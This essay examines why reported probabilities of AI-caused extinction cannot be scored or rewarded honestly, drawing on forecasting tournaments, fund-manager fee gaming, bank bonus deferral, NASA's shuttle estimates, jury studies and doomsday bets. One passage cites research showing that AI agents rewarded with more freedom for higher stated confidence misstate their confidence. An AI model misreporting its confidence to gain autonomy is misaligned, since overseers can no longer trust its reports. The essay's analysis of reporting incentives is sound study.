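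Forecasters disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of the experts between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

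In their view, past success can't settle the matter either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never states a probability below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, some by orders of magnitude. To have a 95% chance of detecting this from their scores, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

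Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each one separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. But no forecaster has a record that long, and we might learn nothing about a forecaster's judgment of AI from her answers about elections or vaccines.

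The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by the middle of 2025, and that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Their scores therefore gave no reason to prefer one group's extinction forecast to the other's, though better-chosen questions about smaller events might.

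Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about forecasters exaggerating the risk. They note that the logarithmic scoring rule deters understating it, because the penalty is infinite for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but after extinction nobody would be alive to impose that penalty. Humanity's survival so far can't show whether a forecaster is far too complacent or far too alarmed.

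They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to justify its restrictions on people, such as a ban on the open release of AI models, in a way those people could reasonably accept, and that an expert's hunch doesn't do this. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one.

The usual reply is that officials have to decide anyway. Suppose a licensing rule for AI developers would be worth its cost only if the chance of extinction this century is above 0.2%. An official who rejects the rule as not worth its cost is acting as if the chance is lower, whether or not she writes a number down. The tournament's figures would help her here, since more than half of each group gave an estimate above 0.2%. If the threshold were 1%, the median expert would favour the rule and the median superforecaster would oppose it, and she could not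 use a scoring record to decide whom to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgment about how likely extinction is under different policies. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Another raised the more practical problem that a single probability doesn't show which safety measures the forecaster assumed. For an asteroid, a forecaster can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies try, for commercial reasons, to make their products controllable. The reader thought this made probabilities of AI catastrophe useless, but the lack of a baseline is a good reason to ask for two probabilities, one with the proposed rule and one without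 it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Scott Alexander defends stating a number even when little evidence supports it. He compares a fair coin with a coin biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is 50% for both, although people know far more about the first. He argues that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. The alternative is a word such as "unlikely", which is as vague as a company's "low". This is a good argument for stating the number, but it doesn't give an official a reason to trust the number. She needs the forecaster's evidence and reasoning, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to publish.

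An extinction forecast can carry information even if nobody can score it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Physicists have used data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy the world's harvests. Nobody will ever pay those scientists for being right about the impact that kills everyone, but their estimate is informative because it depends on evidence that other people can check. If astronomers had counted ten times as many impacts, the estimate would be higher.

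Estimates for AI have much weaker evidence behind them, which is the strongest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The strength of the evidence will vary from one report to the next. A developer may base its figure on tests of its model and on how often its safeguards have failed, or it may be guessing. A regulator can find out which by asking what result would have changed the figure and by how much.

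## Why those who report rarely face the outcome

A regulator can learn little from decades of survival about whose estimate was right, and the people who signed the reports will have left their jobs long before those decades have passed. Suppose humanity has a 0.5% chance of going extinct each year. The chance of extinction by 2100, about 74 years away, is then 1 − 0.995^74, or 31%. If a company's head of safety stays for five years, the chance that extinction happens while she is in the job is only 1 − 0.995^5, or 2.5%.

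About fifteen people would hold that job in turn before 2100. Each would have a 97.5% chance of finishing her five years without human extinction, assuming humanity still existed when she started. Leaving the company doesn't protect her from extinction, but her employer can promote or dismiss her only while she works there. A forecast for 2100 will not have resolved by the time she leaves unless humanity has already gone extinct.

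Chief executives stay somewhat longer. The *Global CEO Turnover Index*, which the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates compiles from 13 stock-market indices, puts the average tenure of those who left in 2025 at 7.1 years. The average varies a good deal, and rose from 6.6 years in the first quarter of 2025 to 10.0 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026). One reason may be that so few people leave. O'Kelley and Combe, in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, counted only 101 departures worldwide in the first half of 2026.

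| Years in post | Chance of extinction in that time, at 0.5% a year | Share of the risk to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 7.1 (average for chief executives who left in 2025) | 3.5% | 11% |
| 10.0 (average for those who left in early 2026) | 4.9% | 16% |
| 30 | 14.0% | 45% |

Even a founder who ran the company for thirty years would leave with more than half of the risk still ahead. The table also overstates how much of the risk falls within a reporter's remaining tenure, because it counts from her first day. A chief executive who signs a risk report halfway through a ten-year tenure has only five years left.

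### How a fund manager can hide a rare loss

Investors have a similar problem with fund managers. A manager who takes a small chance of ruin every year may look brilliant for a decade, collect his bonuses and retire before the ruin comes. Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) calculates how much a manager with no skill can earn this way. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), sets out the method step by step.

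Suppose a skilled manager beats a safe bond by 10% every year. The bond pays 5%, so her fund grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.05, or 15.5% a year. An unskilled manager with $100 million wants to match her record. He sells 110 million contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 if a share index is below a certain level on a set date soon. He picks the level so that each contract sells for one eleventh of a dollar. The sale brings in $10 million, so his fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.

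If the index stays above the level, he keeps the whole $110 million, puts it in bonds for the rest of the year and reports a return of 15.5%. The chance of this is at least ten in eleven. If the index falls below the level, the buyers take everything and the fund has nothing left. Ten elevenths of $110 million is $100 million, so on average he has added nothing. But until the fund crashes, his results are identical to hers, and he doesn't need to know how she gets them. If he repeats this for ten years, he has a 38.6% chance of never crashing.

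The theorem generalises this example. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₜ be the factors by which a skilled manager beats the benchmark in each of *t* years, none of them below 1. An unskilled manager can produce the same sequence with a probability of at least

1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ)

Under any contract in which fees depend on returns and are never negative, his expected fee each year is at least as large a share of his fund's expected value as hers is of her fund's. With the common "two and twenty" contract (2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the excess return), he can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years from a fund that starts with $100 million. She would earn more than $80 million because her fund actually grows faster.

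The proof assumes that the manager can trade fairly priced options on an asset whose price follows the standard random-walk model of finance, and that investors see his returns but not his positions. The pay comparison is in expected dollars, which a cautious manager might not care about. Foster and Young answer that he could start several funds with independent bets, and his average pay across them would be close to the expected figure.

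Foster and Young then test the usual remedies, such as holding back the performance bonus until the fund closes after ten years. If the fund survives, it will have grown to about $352 million, and the unskilled manager's bonus will be about $43 million. They mistakenly call this the expected bonus. The fund has only a 38.6% chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is about $17 million. The correction weakens their example, but their conclusion holds, because $17 million is a lot of money for a strategy that costs almost nothing to run, and the manager also collects management fees in the meantime.

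Any penalty for bad results that keeps out the unskilled manager will also keep out the skilled one. The penalty could be a deposit that each manager puts down and investors keep if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have invested that money herself and, over ten years, turned each dollar into $2.59, measured against the bond. She will therefore take the job only if her fee is more than $1.59 for each dollar she deposits. The unskilled manager has one chance in 2.59 of collecting the fee and otherwise loses his deposit, so the job becomes worthwhile for him at the same fee.

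The 2010 article concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on their returns alone. Deferring pay or taking it back after the manager has received it (clawback) doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's holdings.

### The same trick with a rarer loss

In 199 years out of 200, a developer whose system carries a 0.5% annual risk of extinction will have the same record as a developer whose system is safe. Its chance of getting through five years is 97.5%, compared with 62% for the unskilled fund manager. Foster and Young point out that investors lose just as much to a manager who sincerely believes in his own skill as to a dishonest one, and a developer that sincerely underestimates its risk will also look safe until the extinction happens.

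The developer can gain more from hidden risk than the fund manager can. The fund manager sells his hidden risk at a fair price, so a 0.5% annual chance of ruin earns him only about 0.5% a year in false profit. Nobody charges the developer a fair price for endangering everyone else. If a safety measure would delay a product by six months, the company could gain far more by skipping it than it would lose from the small added chance of its own destruction.

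The theorem is about fees for returns, so it doesn't directly prove anything about risk reports. A regulator can ask the manager for the probability of the crash, which the fund's investors never asked for, and a proper scoring rule could reward him for reporting it honestly. This might work for a fund, because somebody would still be there to pay him after the crash.

### Holding back the pay

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that bankers had been collecting bonuses for risks that came to light only later, so they made banks hold back part of each bonus. The bank can cancel that part before paying it, which is called malus, or demand money back afterwards, which is called clawback.

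Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, applies both deferral and clawback to staff who can seriously affect a bank's risks. The PRA's *Remuneration* rules require larger banks to defer at least 40% of such a person's bonus for four years or more, and 60% of any amount above £660,000. On a £1 million bonus, the bank must hold back at least £468,000 and can release it no faster than in equal yearly parts. Clawback applies for at least seven years, and the bank can extend this to ten for a senior manager if an investigation is open.

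In October 2025 the PRA (2025) cut the time that senior bankers wait for their full bonus from eight years to four. The policy statement, *PS21/25* (2025), cites an internal analysis of how long bad decisions had taken to come to light. About 70% of the bad outcomes had surfaced within four years, but fewer than half within three. Banks in the European Union typically defer bonuses for three to five years (Stephenson Harwood, *Further relaxation of UK bankers remuneration rules*, 2024). In the United States, a listed company that has to correct its accounts must recover executives' excess incentive pay from the previous three financial years, even if they did nothing wrong (National Law Review, *SEC adopts long awaited clawback rules*).

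Some evidence suggests that these rules make people more careful. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with clawback provisions had less volatile share returns, partly because they invested more conservatively. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019), volunteers chose investments for an imaginary bank. Those who would lose their bonus if the project failed in the next period chose high-risk assets less often than those who simply received a share of the return. But when the experimenters paid bonuses only for hitting a high target, every group took more risk and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

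Delaying a reward can also weaken its effect. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) reports an experiment in which strong performance pay made commercial loan officers screen loans more carefully, but the effect was weaker when the pay came later. A forecaster who has to wait decades for her reward would presumably put less work into her forecast too.

None of these studies is about stating probabilities. A banker whose loans go bad can lose her bonus whatever risk she reported, so she has a reason to avoid bad loans but no reason to report their risk honestly. To give her one, the amount she forfeits would have to depend on the probability she reported, so that if the loans went bad she lost more after saying 0.1% than after saying 5%. A regulator could arrange this for a survivable catastrophe by using a proper scoring rule to decide how much of a deferred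 bonus to pay. If an AI system caused a disastrous cyberattack two years after an executive reported the risk, the money and probably the executive would still be there.

The waiting period alone makes deferred bonuses unworkable for extinction risk. The PRA could choose four years because it had a record of how long past failures took to surface. At a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, four years cover about 6% of the risk to 2100, and even the ten-year limit on clawback covers only 16%. To cover 70%, the share on which the PRA based its decision, a company would have to hold back the bonus for about 49 years.

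Such a long deferral might do harm even if the money kept its value. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) models shareholders who want their bankers to take risks because they expect the government to bail the bank out. When a regulator makes these shareholders defer bonuses, they adjust salaries and the size of the bonuses. In the model, deferral reliably reduces risk only if the period is moderate and the bankers have attractive offers elsewhere, and a period far longer than shareholders would choose always increases risk. An AI company's shareholders could adjust pay in the same way, although the result depends on the details of a model made for banks.

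### If the catastrophe is only a few years away

These figures all assume that the danger is spread evenly over the century. Someone worried about AI might reply that the next few years are the riskiest, while companies are building powerful systems with immature safeguards. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year for five years and 0.1% a year after that. The chance of extinction by 2100 is then about 28%, close to the earlier 31%, but about four fifths of it falls within the first five years. A head of safety who started today would be in post for most of the danger, and a five-year deferral would cover it.

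If extinction is close enough to happen during a forecaster's tenure, the timing mismatch largely disappears. But the reward would still be worthless to her after extinction, so she would maximize her expected reward by reporting a probability of zero, even if the forecast covered only the next week.

A forecaster who faces a near-term danger has a strong reason to prevent the catastrophe, since she and her family would die in it. But she has that reason whatever forecast she gives.

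After a survivable catastrophe in the 2080s, unlike after extinction, a payment would still be worth having, but the executive who signed the report in 2026 would be long retired or dead. A regulator could at least partly solve this by taking the deposit from the company, which may outlast its managers, or by paying the executive's heirs.

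## Why reported numbers tend to lean low

The executive who signs a risk report will probably have left the company before any catastrophe comes, but she will face the reaction to her estimate within weeks. Regulators, customers, insurers and the company's own lawyers will read it and act on it long before anyone knows whether it was right.

| Number she reports | Soon after she files it | Later, if humanity survives | If humanity dies out |
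|---|---|---|---|
| High | Stricter rules, nervous customers, a document that plaintiffs can use | A reputation for false alarm | Nobody left to give her credit |
| Low | Quicker approval, easier sales | She seems to have been right | Nobody left to blame her |

The low number does better as long as humanity survives, and both numbers do equally badly if humanity dies out. The low number would count against the forecaster only after a catastrophe that humanity survived, because an inquiry could then ask why she chose it. Even then, a high number could hurt the company by showing that it knew of the danger and went ahead.

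### When the number itself has a price

A proper scoring rule makes an honest report the best choice only if the report affects nothing except the score. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that state their confidence before acting and get more freedom when they state higher confidence. They prove that this kind of side benefit makes the agent's best report differ from its honest one. A company filing a risk report has the opposite incentive, since it benefits from reporting a lower risk.

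Suppose the event is an ordinary one, so that the Brier rule works as intended, and the largest possible reward is *K*. Suppose also that the company loses business in proportion to the probability it states, at a rate of *c* for a stated probability of 100%. Then

best report = *p* − *c*/(2*K*)

or zero, if that is negative. If *K* is $1 million and each percentage point costs the company only $1,000 in sales, *c* is $100,000 and the best report is five percentage points too low. A company that believes 8% will report 3%, and one that believes 4% will report zero. If each point costs $1 million, the regulator would need a maximum reward of $50 billion to keep the error down to a tenth of a percentage point.

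A licensing threshold can also lead a developer to underreport risk, at even lower cost. If the regulator approves any system with a stated risk of 1% or less, a developer that believes the risk is 3% gives up an expected $400 of a $1 million reward by reporting 1%, which is less than almost any licence is worth.

For extinction, the reward already favours a report of zero, so the scoring rule and the commercial pressure push in the same direction.

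### Two estimates for the space shuttle

NASA had a strong interest in a low number, and its case is unusually well documented. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the investigating commission's report, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

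The managers did not base their figure on the record of similar rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each shuttle flight used two of these rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

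Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a study found solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA chose to assume a far lower rate, somewhere from one failure in 1,000 launches to one in 10,000. According to the Air Force, those responsible then ignored the study's own failure data, apparently on the sponsor's instructions.

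Until the Challenger accident, the shuttle's record slightly favoured the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight over the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights in a row were 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate, but the loss of the 25th was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 times and lost two crews. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is 39% if the risk is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

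The strongest evidence against the managers was therefore the disaster itself, which investigators could use only because they were still alive to study it. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and it fell substantially only after the Challenger accident and the loss of Columbia in 2003 had shown NASA where the danger lay.

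The engineers had been too optimistic as well. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman 2011) relays a Florida Today report on a retrospective NASA study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last. At those rates, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky, or the study, which drew on knowledge of both accidents, set the early risk somewhat too high.

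Some of the error was honest ignorance. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. If the real risk was 1 in 10, a careful analyst would have said about 1 in 50. The managers' figure was 1 in 100,000, which is 2,000 times lower than the analyst's.

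Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep the money coming, or that they may have sincerely believed the figure. There is some support for each explanation. The shuttle was politically unpopular, and Jones says that NASA exaggerated its performance to win support. But he also reports the sociologist Diane Vaughan's conclusion that the people who approved Challenger's last flight believed they were following the rules. An organisation that needs a low number may get one without anyone lying if it listens mainly to people who already believe the number is low.

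NASA had also had trouble with a high risk estimate during the Apollo programme, when one of its analyses gave a less than 5% chance of success. The agency's head thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then reached the Moon and lost nobody in space, which seemed to prove the analysts wrong. Jones thinks everyone was so careful because they knew the danger. A warning can therefore look like a false alarm afterwards if people respond to it by taking precautions.

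### How juries treat companies that analyse a risk

If a car maker studies a danger and decides against a repair, a plaintiff's lawyer can read the study to a jury. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs used a 1973 company memo that valued preventing fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. They said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. In an earlier case over a fatal fire in a GM truck, the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, and jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that GM "knew".

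*Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors punish a company for the risk analysis itself. In the study, 489 people eligible for jury service read a case about a fatal defect in a car's electrical system. The company had chosen not to spend $40 million to prevent ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. Each group read a different account of how the company had decided, then said whether it should pay punitive damages and how much. A follow-up study with 206 people added more versions of the account. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results of both studies.

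| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of cost and risk | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the sum the court had awarded in compensation | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which played no part in the design | 89% | $3 million |
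| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The median award against the company that used the government's method was ten times the median award against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure served as an anchor that jurors felt they had to exceed to teach the company a lesson. The explanation in the last version removed the penalty.

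These experiments only partly support the ledger. They varied whether and how a company weighed lives against money, but not the size of the probability it stated, so they can't show that jurors would punish a 5% estimate more than a 0.1% one. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the results for the sake of argument but doubts that hindsight bias explains them, since every participant read about the same accident. He thinks they may reflect a clash between the logic of risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. If so, a bare probability might offend jurors less than a calculation that puts a price on lives. But a developer that wrote out the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks would produce much the same kind of document as GM's memo.

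Viscusi believes that such verdicts led car makers to stop writing things down. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars because of faulty ignition switches linked to at least thirteen deaths. The 315-page report GM commissioned mentioned no safety study of the switch, and the company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". The government's fine for failing to report the problem was $35 million, less than 1% of the punitive award in the Malibu case. Viscusi infers the motive from the missing studies, and GM may have had other reasons for its silence.

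His remedy is a legal safe harbour. A company could use a sound analysis in its own defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it. The company would lose this protection if it had rejected a safety measure that its analysis favoured. A similar rule for AI developers would make reporting a high number less of a legal risk, but it would not change how customers respond to that number, or how a regulator weighs it when deciding whether to grant a licence.

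### What a high number can earn

Some people gain from high numbers. A frightening probability gets a researcher into the news and can help a safety organisation raise money or a company recruit people who want to work on the most important problem they can find. Anthropic's founders say in the prospectus for the company's share sale that they created it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and that appeal depends on the dangers being serious. A large developer might also welcome strict rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

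Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. She addresses the effects of this talk and leaves open whether the executives believe what they say, as many of them may. But a regulator who suspects companies of understating their estimates should be equally suspicious of an advocate whose funding depends on alarm.

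The usual penalty for exaggeration is a reputation for false alarm, which a forecaster can largely escape by choosing a date as distant as 2300, when nobody alive today will be around to be embarrassed. With a close date, the penalty can be unfairly harsh. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). If life is normal in November 2027, many people will say he was wrong. But a normal year would be weak evidence against his forecast, because it is only 1.24 times as likely if the true chance was 1% as it is if the chance was 20%.

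### What company insiders say and what companies file

Other insiders besides Christiano have given high figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that his estimate covers the next decade.

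Hubinger's figure and Anthropic's August rating of "low" for misalignment cover different risks. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for AI in general over ten years, including systems that nobody has built yet, while Anthropic rated the danger from its own models. Someone could consistently believe both, so the apparent conflict does not prove that Anthropic understated the risk in its report.

The share prospectus is far more alarming in tone, and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than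 four times as long as Meta's. But the section's length doesn't show how probable the risks are, and the warnings that Ortutay quotes describe what "could" happen without attaching a figure to it.

The law encourages companies to warn of extinction without estimating its probability. Investors who lose money can sue a company that left a serious risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to add warnings. They have no similar reason to add a number, which someone could later compare with an internal estimate or with the company's conduct. A company can therefore write many pages about extinction without saying whether it thinks the chance is 10% or 0.01%.

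### Which way a formal report leans

A developer benefits from sounding alarmed mostly when it talks about AI in general. Saying "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" can attract recruits and support rules that bind every developer. "Our newest model has a 10% chance of killing everyone" would give regulators a reason to stop that model and customers a reason to buy from another company. A developer can therefore gain by giving a high number in an interview and a low one in its own risk report.

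A company that must file a formal report on its own system with an authority that can delay or forbid a release is almost certainly under pressure to report low numbers. How far companies give in to that pressure is unknown. The shuttle case shows that managers with a programme to protect can understate a risk by a factor of thousands, but it is a single case, and people remember it because the accident exposed the error. The jury experiments show a penalty for putting an analysis on paper. No comparable evidence shows that an AI developer has reported a lower probability of extinction than its staff privately believed, and the verbal ratings that Anthropic publishes are too vague to test.

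Other reporters may overstate the risk. A safety charity sells no product that a high figure could endanger, and its donors may give more when they are alarmed. A regulator who receives numbers from both kinds of reporter should not assume that their errors cancel out.

Feynman found the gap at NASA by comparing managers' estimates with engineers' estimates. A regulator could make the same comparison by asking a developer's technical staff for their own estimates in confidence. A large difference would be a reason to question the official figure, but the staff's figure could also be wrong. NASA's engineers seem to have underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

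## Bets in which the money is paid first

Someone who expects humanity to die out can't collect her winnings afterwards, but an optimist can pay her now. If humanity survives to an agreed date, she repays more than she received. If it doesn't, she has already had the use of the money. The bet is still on extinction itself, and it differs from an ordinary reward for accuracy only in that she is paid before the outcome is known.

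In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under Caplan's published terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world.

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side in several similar bets. In one, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, due on the same date as in Caplan's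 bet with Yudkowsky.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if humanity survives | Years | Yearly interest after inflation | Pessimist gains if her probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 | about 20% | 46% |

The last column assumes that the pessimist spends the money before any catastrophe and would accept 2% a year, after inflation, to put off spending it. For her, $100 in 2017 was worth as much as $129 in 2030. Her expected repayment is $200 times the chance of survival, which is less than $129 only if she puts the chance of extinction above 35%. Colbourn put his own chance of never having to repay Grilo at about 50%, only just above the break-even figure. Grilo guessed the risk of extinction was one in ten million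 a year.

### How the bet resembles a loan

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of a bet of $100 now against $200 in ten years. These are the cash flows of a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest paid at the end.

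The option of an ordinary loan weakens the break-even figures. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% after inflation, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of the $200 he would owe Caplan, and in almost the same circumstances. The loan is the better deal whether he thinks extinction is 1% likely or 99% likely. His belief would affect how much he wanted to borrow, which is why some economists look for such beliefs in lending rates across the economy.

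The 35% and 46% thresholds therefore apply only to people who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Colbourn had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, but could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate a €10,000 debt would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028, and a commenter told him he would have done better to borrow. Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to show he was serious about the danger. He also thought that a euro given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than two in 2028.

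Yudkowsky had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he proposed to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Anyone who inferred either man's probability of extinction from the bet's terms would therefore get it wrong.

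### Turning the bet into a scoring rule

Even if both sides cared only about money, a bet on fixed terms could show only whether the pessimist's probability was above or below one threshold. A regulator who wants the number itself can let the terms vary with the report. The reporter states a probability *r*. She receives 2*r* − *r*² at once, and repays 2*r* if humanity survives to the horizon. If she believes the probability of extinction is *p*, she expects to gain

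2*r* − *r*² − (1 − *p*) · 2*r* = 2*pr* − *r*² = *p*² − (*r* − *p*)²

The reporter's expected gain is greatest when the probability of extinction she reports, *r*, equals the probability she believes, *p*. Suppose the regulator multiplies every payment by $1,000 and she believes 10%. If she says 10%, she receives $190 now and repays $200 if humanity survives, which she thinks is 90% likely, so she expects to gain $10. If she says 0%, she gains nothing. If she says 20%, she receives $360 and expects to repay $360, so she again expects to gain nothing.

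The rule is the Brier score with the payment times changed. It rewards the reporter according to how much better her score is than that of somebody who said 0%. Her score would be better by 2*r* − *r*² after a catastrophe and worse by *r*² after survival. The regulator pays her the catastrophe reward in advance, and if she survives, she pays back the difference between that and the survival reward. Any proper scoring rule can work this way.

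In theory, paying in advance restores the $10 advantage that honesty has on an ordinary question. This works only if the reporter values a dollar now and a dollar at the horizon equally, spends the advance before any extinction, and repays her debt.

### When interest matters more than extinction

People generally prefer money now to money later. If each dollar of repayment counts for only *d* dollars today, the reporter maximizes 2*r* − *r*² − 2*r*(1 − *p*)*d*, and

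best report = 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*

At 3% interest over five years, *d* is 0.863. A reporter who believes the risk is 1% should then report 15%, and one who believes it is zero should report 14%. For a horizon of 2100, both should report about 89%, so the regulator would learn their interest rate but almost nothing about the risk of extinction.

Charging interest on the repayment corrects this only if the regulator knows almost exactly the rate at which the reporter discounts future money. The table shows the best reports over five years when the regulator charges 3%.

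| Rate at which she discounts | Best report if she believes 1% | Best report if she believes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 3% | 1% | 10% |
| 4% | 5.7% | 14.2% |

A young company may need a return of 15% or more on its money, while a rich one may accept 5%. If both believed the risk was 1%, they would file very different reports.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters respond to the timing of rewards. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a proper scoring rule generally stops being proper when forecasters discount the future and one outcome is rewarded sooner than another. They also compare two kinds of question on Metaculus, which awards points as soon as a question resolves. Some questions, such as who will win an election, resolve on a scheduled date. Others are about whether something will happen before a deadline, so a yes can be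 rewarded early but a no only at the deadline. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the others only 17.1%. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same person and adjusted for topic.

A shared misjudgment about sudden events might explain part of this. But forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which fits the incentive better than a general habit of forecasting too high. Most of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and the usual reward was reputation. The distortion could be far larger over decades and with real money. Hoga and Lehmann also consider raising later rewards to offset the discount, but note that this requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate. They prefer making every payment on one fixed date, which for extinction would bring back the original problem.

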